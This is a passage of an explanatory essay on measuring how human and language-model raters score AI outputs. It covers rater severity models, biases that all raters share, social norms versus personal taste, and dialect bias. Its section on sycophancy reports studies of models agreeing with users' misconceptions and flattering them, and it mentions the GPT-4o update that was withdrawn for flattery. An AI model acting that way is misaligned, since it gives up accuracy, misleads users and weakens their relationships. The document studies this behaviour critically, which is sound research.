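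Raters must also have some outputs in common. If the strict rater scores only outputs 1 to 100 and the lenient rater only outputs 101 to 200, low scores in the first batch could come from a harsh rater or from bad outputs, and the model fits equally well either way. On an output that both have scored, the difference between their log odds is

(quality − 0.5) − (quality + 0.5) = −1.0

When two raters score the same outputs, the quality of those outputs cancels out of the comparison, leaving the difference in the raters' severity. The model can also link raters indirectly, placing A, B and C on one scale if A shares outputs with B and B shares others with C. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that extra ratings per output don't help enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material.

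### What misfit statistics show

The fitted model predicts an average score for every combination of output, rater and criterion. The residual is the actual score minus that prediction. Two standard statistics, infit and outfit, average a rater's squared residuals relative to the noise the model predicts. Outfit is more sensitive to a few very surprising scores. A value near 1 means the rater is about as noisy as predicted, and a value well above 1 suggests an erratic rater. A value well below 1 means the scores are too predictable, as they would be if the rater scored every criterion from one overall impression.

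The standard model treats all raters as equally consistent, as Mignemi and colleagues point out, and an erratic rater violates that assumption. Some extensions multiply the right-hand side by a number for each rater, which is small for raters whose scores barely follow quality. An erratic rater with a multiplier of 0.5 and no severity gives our output of quality 1.0 the higher score 62% of the time, the same as the strict rater. But for a bad output, with a quality of −1.0, the strict rater gives the higher score 18% of the time and the erratic one 38%.

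Residuals can also show that one number per output is not enough. The standard model gives each output a single quality score for all criteria. In the loan example, Answer A should score high for correctness and low for tone, and Answer B the reverse. The difficulty term shifts the scores of all outputs by the same amount, so it can't represent this contrast, which ends up in the residuals. Correcting for severity can therefore make ratings fairer without splitting them into components.

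Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found such leftover structure in scores for 1,600 news summaries. They fitted the statistical model separately to eight human raters and to 17 language models acting as judges. After allowing for severity and difficulty, the language-model judges still had unusually large residuals on consistency, which is whether the summary's facts match the article. A summary counted as "hard" for a group if its average residual was above that group's overall median. On consistency, 75% of summaries were hard for the language-model judges and 51% for the humans. On coherence, 35% were hard for the language-model judges and 57% for the humans. A "hard" rating may reflect disagreement among raters or a poor fit of the statistical model, as well as a difficult summary.

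The two groups' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation was 0.41 when Cong and colleagues used just the seven larger judges, and 0.69 when they also dropped the five crowd workers and kept the three experts. Correcting for severity had not made the crowd workers interchangeable with the experts. The crowd workers may have been less consistent or may have valued different things, and a single severity term can't correct for either.

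### Correcting human ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI collected while studying how human feedback improves summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on content coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained on human feedback, other models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences.

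Agreement between raters was modest. It was 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy, on a measure that allows for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Raters could check each statement against the article, which may be why they agreed most on accuracy. Most raters gave many 7s, but three were consistently strict and three consistently lenient. One of the strict raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

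The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, a model trained on summaries from the same news sources ranked second, and a model trained on human feedback ranked third. After correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked first and second, above even the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the new leader had been scored by severe raters who favored the middle of the scale, especially Rater 10. But a version of the analysis with no rater terms had already lifted that model from third to second, so correcting for raters doesn't account for the whole change.

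The new ranking may not be the right one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a rater's severity alone should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount and had little effect on the order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each system because a single model with a term for each system could not be estimated. Each fit needs its own zero point, and the comparison between systems depends on how those points are aligned. They call the work a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to show that the corrected ranking was more accurate. The study does show that a developer's choice of statistical model can change which system appears best.

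### Language models as raters of hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare nine language models with human raters. They drew on a public collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment was negative or disrespectful to whether it called for violence or genocide. The latent variable here is how hateful a comment is, so a "severe" rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

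Sachdeva and Boudol first fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated the severities and thresholds of nine language models on that human scale. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

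A single severity value for each model did not describe the models' ratings well. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models were especially likely to answer yes to the general question about hate speech, but less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. In one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models saw violence, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models said that it called for genocide. The models seem to have read the questions about severe content more literally than the humans did.

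Severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Of 126 terms combining a model with a target group, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their general severity predicted, while most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. With thousands of comments per model, even small differences can be significant, so the count is better evidence that such biases are common than that they are large.

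Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to call comments hateful. The effect was significant for the four least capable models. The largest shift was in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores fell by a factor of 1.84. If the model had been equally likely to give either score, its chance of giving the higher one would fall to 35%.

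Some of these problems would not have shown up in agreement scores alone. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with each other (0.758, where 1 is perfect), but their thresholds were out of order. "Strongly agree" was in places easier to reach than "agree", so a higher score did not reliably mean a more hateful comment.

Because the humans defined the scale, the study measures how models differ from people and can't show which is right. If the human raters as a group underestimated how hateful comments about some minority were, a model that judged those comments correctly would appear biased by exactly the size of the humans' error.

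### A pre-registered audit of essay judges

In the single-author preprint *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested twelve language models as essay markers, with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. In the main part, each model scored 977 Portuguese-language essays three times. Students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where essays receive up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The reference scores came from the websites where the students had submitted them.

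Compared with those scores, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points too high out of 1,000, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points too low. Every model's correlation with the human scores was still between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation doesn't measure severity. Subtracting 189 points from every essay would leave it unchanged. On a set of English essays, the highest and lowest averages among the model judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the task, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The range across eleven judges will normally be wider than the gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the judges' averages was also 8 to 15 times the value estimated from the human pairs.

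Sunkavalli then tried to correct the scores using a sample of human-marked essays as anchors. With 100 anchors, subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Also stretching or shrinking the scores reduced it only to 154. Most of the error therefore did not come from judges being too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount.

The remaining error matters when scores are used to pass or fail essays. With a threshold of 600 points, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction more than halved the total error, but the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays, judged against the website scores, which contain errors of their own.

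The correction also applies only to the conditions in which it was estimated. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on average. Changing from five separate scores to one overall score also changed how severe some judges were. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that changing the scoring protocol shifted the average scores of four model raters by 22 to 46 points out of 100.

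Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect by checking whether a judge's residuals on the five competencies were correlated, for example whether a judge that scored an essay unexpectedly high on grammar also scored it unexpectedly high on argument. The average correlation was 0.26 for the model judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. The difference narrowly met the margin set in advance for a stronger halo in the models, but the humans had scored different essays, in another language, on different qualities.

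When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same qualities as the humans, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median model had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two humans. On the other, it had a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because this check was added after the first result was known. The correlations also depend heavily on which other raters are included, and the same humans had correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to them alone.

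One likely reason is that the many-facet model estimates an essay's quality from the whole panel's ratings. With two humans and eleven language models on the panel, the language models' ratings largely determine that estimate. A human who sees merit that those ratings don't reflect will give unexpectedly high scores on several competencies at once, which will look like a halo in the residuals. There is clearer evidence that asking for each competency in a separate request helps. Doing so roughly halved the correlation in the six cheaper models, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

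### Dividing up the variation in scores

Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. If every rater scores every output on every criterion, an analyst can split the total variance among outputs, raters, criteria and their combinations. A large share for outputs means some are better than others overall. A large share for raters means they differ in severity. A large share for the combination of outputs and criteria means outputs have different strengths, as the two loan answers do.

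Sunkavalli calculated these shares for the total scores on the Portuguese essays:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Judges differing over particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same judge rescoring the same essay | 7.8% |

The shares help a developer decide what to collect more of. Averaging four scores of each essay from one judge would divide only the last row by four, raising the share of variance due to essays and topics from 60% to 64%. Averaging one score from each of four similar but different judges would divide all three lower rows by four, raising that share to 86%.

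A higher share of variance due to essays shows that another panel of the same kind would give similar scores. It doesn't show that the scores are correct, because that variance includes anything about an essay that all the judges react to in the same way.

### A bias that every rater shares

Suppose that every rater overrates assertive answers by 0.8 on the scale of the many-facet model. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues with cautious and assertive answers gives reason to suspect such a bias, though 0.8 is an invented figure. Let a be 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for any other. The log odds of the higher score become

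quality + 0.8a − severity − difficulty − threshold

Now define apparent quality as quality + 0.8a. Substituting it gives

apparent quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

If all the raters favor assertive answers to the same degree, the model can't separate that bias from the quality of the answer. For example, raters whose bias adds 0.8 to an assertive answer of quality 0.5 produce the same pattern of scores as unbiased raters judging an answer of quality 1.3. The model fits both cases equally well, so neither misfit statistics nor more ratings would reveal the difference. The corrected scores would therefore rank the assertive answer above a cautious answer of quality 1.0, even though the cautious answer is better.

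The severity term can't absorb the bias, because the model learns severity by comparing raters on the same output. For an assertive answer and two raters, that comparison is

(quality + 0.8 − severity₁) − (quality + 0.8 − severity₂) = severity₂ − severity₁

The 0.8 cancels, just as quality does. The step that allows severity to be measured without knowing the output's quality also hides any bias the raters share.

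Adding a term for each rater's reaction to assertive answers corrects only for differences between raters. If half of the raters overrate such answers by 1.2 and the other half by 0.4, the average of 0.8 remains in the quality estimates. The estimated rater terms are +0.4 for the first half and −0.4 for the second, so the second half appears to be biased against assertive answers even though it favours them.

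A shared bias can make ratings look more reliable. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and rater error has a variance of 0.5, so quality accounts for 67% of the variance in scores. If half of the answers are assertive, regardless of their quality, and all raters score assertive answers 0.8 points higher, the bias adds 0.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16 to the variance between outputs. Differences between outputs then account for 1.16 of a total variance of 1.66, or 70%. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that raters can agree on a biased assessment.

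Adding raters can make a majority vote less accurate when the raters share a bias. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it 35% of the time on a panel of three and 25% on a panel of eleven. But if an assertive tone raises each rater's chance to 60%, the majority accepts it 65% of the time on a panel of three and 75% on a panel of eleven. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) prove that no fixed panel size is guaranteed to give the same result as the truth. They also show that one rater can rank two automatic classifiers correctly while a panel of three ranks them the wrong way round.

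When a classifier shares its raters' errors, its agreement with them can mislead a developer. If raters label 100 items and get 90 right, a perfect classifier agrees with them on those 90. A second classifier that copies all 10 of the raters' mistakes and makes 10 of its own on other items also agrees with them on 90, but only 80 of its answers are correct. A reward model is especially likely to resemble the second classifier, since developers train it to reproduce raters' choices.

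### What would expose a shared bias

To detect the bias, an analyst needs information beyond the same raters' unaided judgements. The most direct source is a set of outputs whose correctness is already known. Raters would judge whether each answer is right, and the set would include assertive and cautious wrong answers with equally obvious errors. If raters accept 38% of the cautious wrong answers, a bias of 0.8 would raise the figure to 58% for the assertive ones. Resnick and colleagues advise scoring classifiers against the truth wherever it is available, even if that is only for part of the data. For instance, a classifier's reading of a medical image can often be checked against a later biopsy.

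Where correctness is hard to establish, experts with enough time and good sources can score some of the outputs. The analyst then uses those outputs as anchors, fixing their quality at the experts' values, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with values from ordinary human raters. The anchors have to vary in the feature that may cause the bias. If all of them are cautious, the analyst can't detect the raters' preference for assertive answers. Suppose instead that half are assertive, and that raters score those 0.8 too high and the cautious ones correctly. The average error is 0.4, and subtracting it from every score leaves assertive answers 0.4 too high and cautious ones 0.4 too low, so assertive answers keep their 0.8 advantage. The analyst needs to estimate the error separately for each kind of answer. Even then, experts who shared the raters' preference for assertive prose would hide the bias.

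A researcher can also run a randomised experiment like the one proposed for the loan answer, with an assertive and a cautious version of the same text. The difference in log odds between them is then

(quality + 0.8 − severity) − (quality − severity) = 0.8

on average, because both versions have the same underlying quality and random assignment balances the raters' severities. This works even if nobody knows how good the answer is. It does require the researcher to decide that tone should not count towards quality.

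What happens after people use an output can provide another test. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) recommends that education researchers check whether labels predict the intended outcome and whether systems trained on them improve learning. For the loan answers, a developer could ask users some weeks later when they expect to make their last payment.

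## Can social acceptability be told apart from personal taste?

If every rater overrates assertive answers, their agreement hides an error. But when nearly everyone in a group calls an answer rude, their agreement is much of what makes it rude in that group, so an analyst will want to keep that judgment in the score. It is hard to tell whether the raters are applying a rule the group shares or expressing a dislike that many of its members happen to have.

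### Liking, approving and expecting approval

A rater who marks down the curt Answer A in the loan example may be expressing more than personal taste. They may believe that nobody should answer an honest question so curtly, whatever other people think, or they may expect most people to disapprove of it. Taste, conviction and expectation can differ within one person. Someone might enjoy blunt corrections and see nothing wrong with them, but know that colleagues would find them rude.

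*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) defines a social norm as a collective perception of how appropriate different actions are, which members of a group jointly recognise and expect one another to know. On this definition, a norm differs from a custom, which is what people usually do, and from a private conviction. Hymes likewise distinguished what is appropriate from what people actually say.

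Krupka and Weber then assume that a person who chooses an action a weighs its payoff against the norm:

u(a) = V(payoff of a) + γN(a)

N(a) runs from −1 for a very inappropriate action to +1 for a very appropriate one, and γ is how much the person cares about doing the appropriate thing. If we replace the payoff with how much the rater likes an answer, the formula describes a preference rating that mixes taste with social acceptability. The rating depends only on the total, so an analyst who wants to know N has to measure it separately.

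### Paying people to match the majority

People asked what is appropriate may give their own opinion, so Krupka and Weber paid participants to predict one another's answers. They recruited 199 people from the participant pools of three American universities and described a game in which one person divides $10 with an anonymous stranger. Participants rated every possible division on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Afterwards the experimenter picked one division at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session.

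A participant who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money still earns more by giving the answer that others will give. Participants can't confer, so they have to rely on something they all already know, such as a shared norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people might have converged on it simply because it was in the middle.

The game had two versions. In one, the divider started with the whole $10 and could give some away. In the other, both people started with $5 and the divider could give or take. The table shows average ratings for three of the final divisions, on a scale from −1 to +1.

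| Final division (divider, stranger) | Divider starts with $10 | Both start with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $8, $2 | −0.44 (gives $2) | −0.67 (takes $3) |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 (gives $4) | −0.09 (takes $1) |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 (gives $5) | 0.93 (does nothing) |

The stranger ends up with the same amount of money in each row, but people judged taking more harshly than giving too little. The norm applied to the action as well as its result. Corrections may work the same way, since whether most people accept one can depend on how the model tells the user about the mistake.

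The spread of ratings also shows whether a norm exists. When the divider gave away the entire $10, 43% of participants called it very appropriate and 26% called it very inappropriate. The average rating was mildly positive, at 0.18, even though participants had no common view. A developer who measured an answer's acceptability this way would need to look at the whole distribution.

Participants could coordinate on something other than the norm, such as a number that stands out in the description. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 people in *The coordinating power of social norms* and found that the method still identified the norm, especially where expectations about proper behaviour were clear. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) compared the answers of dividers, recipients and uninvolved third parties in *Identifying social norms using coordination games* and found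 that a person's role made no difference.

Whether raters need to be paid for matching other people's answers depends on whether they have a stake in the question. In one experiment in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026), 2,512 people did a task and then judged the appropriateness of a pay rule that randomly favoured some of them and penalised others. Without a reward for matching, those who stood to gain rated the rule as more appropriate than those who stood to lose. With the reward, the gap disappeared. In a separate experiment with 1,105 people who had no stake, the reward did not significantly improve attention or understanding. Outside raters can therefore probably answer questions about norms quite well without the reward. But a user whose arithmetic the model has just corrected has a stake in the answer, because calling the correction rude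 may be more comfortable than admitting the mistake.

The result also depends on which group's majority people are trying to match. Fallucchi and colleagues specified the group as other UK participants from the same recruitment site. If a developer asks only what "most people" would say, one rater may think of their family and another of their coworkers.

### A correction that people like and expect others to dislike

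Suppose a developer shows 100 raters two corrections with the same content, one blunt and one gentle. Sixty raters personally prefer the blunt one, and 75 expect most people to call it rude. Because 60 and 75 add up to 35 more than 100, at least 35 raters must prefer the blunt correction even though they expect most people to call it rude.

If all the raters vote according to taste, the blunt correction wins by 60 to 40. If they all vote for whatever they expect others to accept, it loses by 25 to 75. An instruction to "choose the better answer" leaves them free to do either. Let q be the share who vote by taste, and suppose that these raters are typical of the whole group. The blunt correction's share of the vote is then

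0.60q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.35q

which comes to exactly half when q is about 71%. From such a vote a reward model would learn that people don't care whether a correction is blunt, although these raters have clear views on both questions.

Asking all 100 raters whether they themselves consider the blunt correction rude would show whether the 75 are right about other people. If only 20 say yes, the group has misjudged its own opinion, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) documented a case in Saudi Arabia, where most young married men in the sample privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The coordination method can't detect such a mistake because it rewards people for predicting each other's answers, and people who all make the same mistake can still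 do that very well.

Which answer the developer should use depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot to check their own arithmetic can reasonably get as blunt a reply as they like, but someone who asks it to draft a correction to a colleague needs to know how the colleague will take it. A belief that bluntness is rude can affect the colleague's reaction even if the belief is mistaken.

### What disagreement can reveal

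Most preference datasets contain only votes, but some include votes from several people on the same pair of answers. How those people disagree could be a clue to whether their votes reflect social acceptability or personal taste.

| Source of disagreement | Within a group | Between groups | As raters gain expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | People differ | Averages are similar | Little change |
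| Social norm | People mostly agree | Averages differ | Little change |
| Correctness | People differ when checking is hard | Averages differ only if knowledge does | Disagreement shrinks |

For example, suppose that 90% of one community and 20% of another of equal size call an answer rude, so that 55% do overall. The variance of a yes-or-no judgement is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Within the communities it is 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.125. About half of the variation therefore lies between the communities, as we would expect if they had different norms. If 55% of each community had called the answer rude, all of the variation would lie within them, which would suggest personal taste.

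Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two datasets of human votes. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements, often several to a pair. The table lists most of these causes.

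| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

Taste seems to account for much of this disagreement. People disagreed about length even though longer answers tend to win on average, so a single weight for length, like the one in Arena's formula, misrepresents many individual raters. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the raters. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their analysis also didn't compare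 groups of raters, and the votes would look the same whether a dispute about length came from individual taste or from the habits of programmers and teachers.

Some causes of disagreement don't fit any row of the earlier table. When a request has two valid readings, raters with identical tastes, norms and knowledge can disagree because each is judging a different task. Raters may disagree about complexity because they differ in what they can understand, since an explanation that suits a physicist can confuse a beginner. Disagreements about refusals are the most likely to reflect conflicting norms. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which judgements of offensive language varied with people's background and identity. But a rater may also dislike a refusal simply because they wanted an answer.

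The prediction about expertise has weak support so far. As Zhang and colleagues note, raters may miss an error or disagree about how much it matters, and expertise should settle only disputes caused by missed errors. The trained raters in the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues showed no sign of agreeing more on correctness than on general helpfulness. Having a source to check against may matter at least as much as training.

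Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the same datasets, and the models' scores barely reflected the raters' disagreement. One model predicted helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when no rater opposed the majority's choice, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A language model trained on such scores would learn to give the answers that one side prefers.

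### Norms and preferences in five countries

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) put separate questions about taste and norms to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each participant read seven situations in which a local custom conflicted with what someone preferred to do. For instance, at a family dinner in Ukraine, the custom was to finish the meal and compliment the host, but the guest preferred to leave some food to show satisfaction. Participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in that situation would consider appropriate. The table shows how often they chose the preference over the custom.

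| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 |
| UK | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 |
| US | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 |

In Brazil, people allowed themselves more freedom than they thought others would approve of. In the US and South Africa, they followed the custom more often than they thought necessary. Borah and colleagues suggest that some people choose the polite action even when they don't think it's required, so politeness can itself be a personal preference.

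The average differences are mostly small, but averages can hide larger differences between each person's two answers. The UK figures are consistent with only 2% of the paired answers differing, but also with 46% differing, if almost as many people departed from the norm in one direction as in the other. To see how often taste and norm conflict, an analyst has to compare the answers person by person.

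The form may also have influenced the answers, because it told participants which option was the local expectation and which was the personal preference before they said what was appropriate. Even so, South African participants chose the personal preference in 41% of their answers about the norm. They may have doubted that the expectation was real, or thought that most people would excuse an exception.

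The country in which a scene took place predicted people's choices better than anything else Borah and colleagues measured, as expected if norms differ between groups. Contrary to the prediction that members of a group would agree with each other, people agreed least when they judged scenes set in their own country, whose norms they should have known best. One likely explanation is that outsiders have little to go on except the stated custom, whereas people who live in a country know the exceptions and how views differ between generations. A country may also be too large and varied to count as one group. In either case, raters can agree about a norm because they know little about it.

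Borah and colleagues also gave such situations to language models, though the results describe the models rather than any country's norms. When the prompt asked for a balance between custom and preference, GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference in 37% of cases and Mistral 7B in under 1%. The researchers also checked whether the models' answers varied most on the situations that divided people. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the models were small, but the result is a reason not to use a model judge to find out whether a group agrees.

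### Sarcasm, empathy and online communities

People who state their opinions publicly may choose respectable ones. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) used the advice of guests on a Danish radio programme as a guide to Danish norms, but they caution that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about paid raters, who might recommend a nature documentary when they would rather watch reality television. The researchers therefore studied Reddit, where users vote comments up or down in communities with very different habits.

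Li and colleagues studied which attributes of a comment each community rewards. They had a large language model rewrite comments with more or less of one attribute, such as politeness, while keeping the meaning and the other attributes the same. They then trained a small model on pairs of rewrites to recognise which had more of that attribute. They did this for 19 attributes. Nine concern manner, including formality, humour, sarcasm and empathy, and ten are values, such as tradition and achievement. Another model combined these attributes with the text to predict which of two comments had received more net votes. For each comment, it gave the 19 attributes weights that add up to 1. A community's profile is the average of these weights over its comments.

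In tests on 45 communities, PrefPalette's average accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. Its profiles of the communities are easy to recognise. Length mattered in a forum where historians answer questions, sarcasm mattered in one for stories about spitefully following orders to the letter, and empathy mattered in support communities.

Only the votes are human judgements. The attribute scores and weights come from the model, and each weight shows how much the model relies on an attribute to predict votes. Because the weights can't be negative, a high weight for sarcasm doesn't by itself show whether the community likes sarcasm. However, Li and colleagues report that in a check with human evaluators, attributes with high weights correlated positively with what communities preferred.

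The profiles vary between groups, which the earlier table treats as a sign of norms. This variation is weaker evidence of norms when people have sorted themselves into the groups, as they do when they choose their communities. If people who enjoy sarcasm gather in one forum, they will vote for sarcastic comments even if the forum has no rule about sarcasm and each of them votes purely by taste.

A better test would follow people who vote in two communities, since their personal taste should carry over from one to the other. If the same users upvote sarcasm in a forum for spiteful stories and downvote it in a support group, they are probably responding to what each forum considers acceptable, although they may also enjoy different things in different settings. Researchers would need individual voting records, because net vote totals don't show how each person voted.

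### Agreeing with the user

A model can also please people by agreeing with them. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model gives up accuracy or sound judgement to do it. In the loan example, confirming the user's figure of 60 months would be polite but incorrect.

A rater might prefer a sycophantic answer for reasons of correctness, personal taste or social norms. One rater may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct, another may enjoy reading an agreeable answer, and a third may feel that contradicting people is bad manners. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed human preference data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception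 over a correct one. These results show that raters tend to favour agreement, but they don't show which of the three reasons is responsible.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where there is often no factually correct answer. The eleven models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who received sycophantic advice rated it as better and trusted the model more, but became less willing to repair the relationship. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In these cases, the answer the user likes conflicts with the community's norm, and a rating from the user alone records only what the user likes.

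In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An experiment could separate courtesy from agreement by varying both. Raters who know the right number of payments would see one of four answers, which either confirm or correct the user's wrong figure, and do so either warmly or curtly. If raters mark down only the curt correction, they object to the manner, and a developer can train the model to correct people warmly without losing accuracy. If they mark down even the warm correction, they want agreement. Researchers could then use the coordination method to ask another group how appropriate each answer is, which would show whether the raters are following a norm against contradicting people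 or only their own taste.

### When a dialect costs an answer points

When raters judge dialect, they can mistake their own group's norm for a general standard of quality. In African American English, for instance, "I didn't see nothing" is grammatical, but a rater who speaks another variety may call it an error, find it too informal for a chatbot, or dislike how it sounds.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on texts in African American English and matched texts in mainstream English. The models' choices matched human preferences about 4% less often, on average, when the texts were in African American English. The models often scored the mainstream version higher, and they favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in African American English. These findings don't by themselves show where the reward models' bias came from. The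 people whose preferences were used to train them may have marked the dialect down, or the underlying language models may have acquired the bias from the text they were first trained on.

A large, mixed group of raters may still reject a reply that is acceptable to speakers of the dialect it is written in. Suppose that 12% of raters speak the dialect, and that 90% of them find the reply acceptable, compared with 40% of the other raters. Overall, only 46% find it acceptable (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.4), so a majority vote rejects it. Adding more raters in the same proportions would make the same result more likely. The developer has to record which group each rater belongs to and decide which group's norm applies to the conversation.

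A loan calculation is equally correct in either dialect, so its correctness score should not change with the wording. Whether a chatbot should write in African American English is a separate social question, and speakers of the dialect may not answer it as the reward models' critics would expect. Someone can welcome the dialect from a neighbour but find it mocking from a company's software, so raters would need to judge the reply as coming from a chatbot. Context also mattered to Krupka and Weber's participants, who judged giving and taking differently even when the money came out the same.

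### Judgements made up on the spot

All these methods assume that raters have a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may answer quite differently months later. People also form opinions while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect problems with judgements about harm, politics and appropriateness, the ones that matter for social acceptability.

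They propose checking whether a rater's answers stay consistent in four ways:

- over time, by showing the same item again in a later session
- across wordings, by showing items that mean the same but use different words
- across orders, by changing which answer comes first
- across items, by checking whether a rater who objects to one blunt correction also objects to others like it

These checks can't reveal when raters interpret the same question differently, as long as each rater is consistent. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check.

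Ghafouri and colleagues ran versions of the first two checks on existing data. In PRISM, the dataset of conversations rated from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same message differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot.

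That breakdown partly reflects the definitions. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a judgement as having no preference behind it when the content offers no plausible basis for one, so inconsistent ratings of greetings fall into that category almost automatically. PRISM's participants also often saw several models' replies side by side. A participant whose tastes haven't changed might reasonably give a plain greeting 100 beside three worse ones and much less beside three better ones.

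They checked the effect of wording with PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a model is. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request is just as dangerous but sounds more like ordinary engineering.

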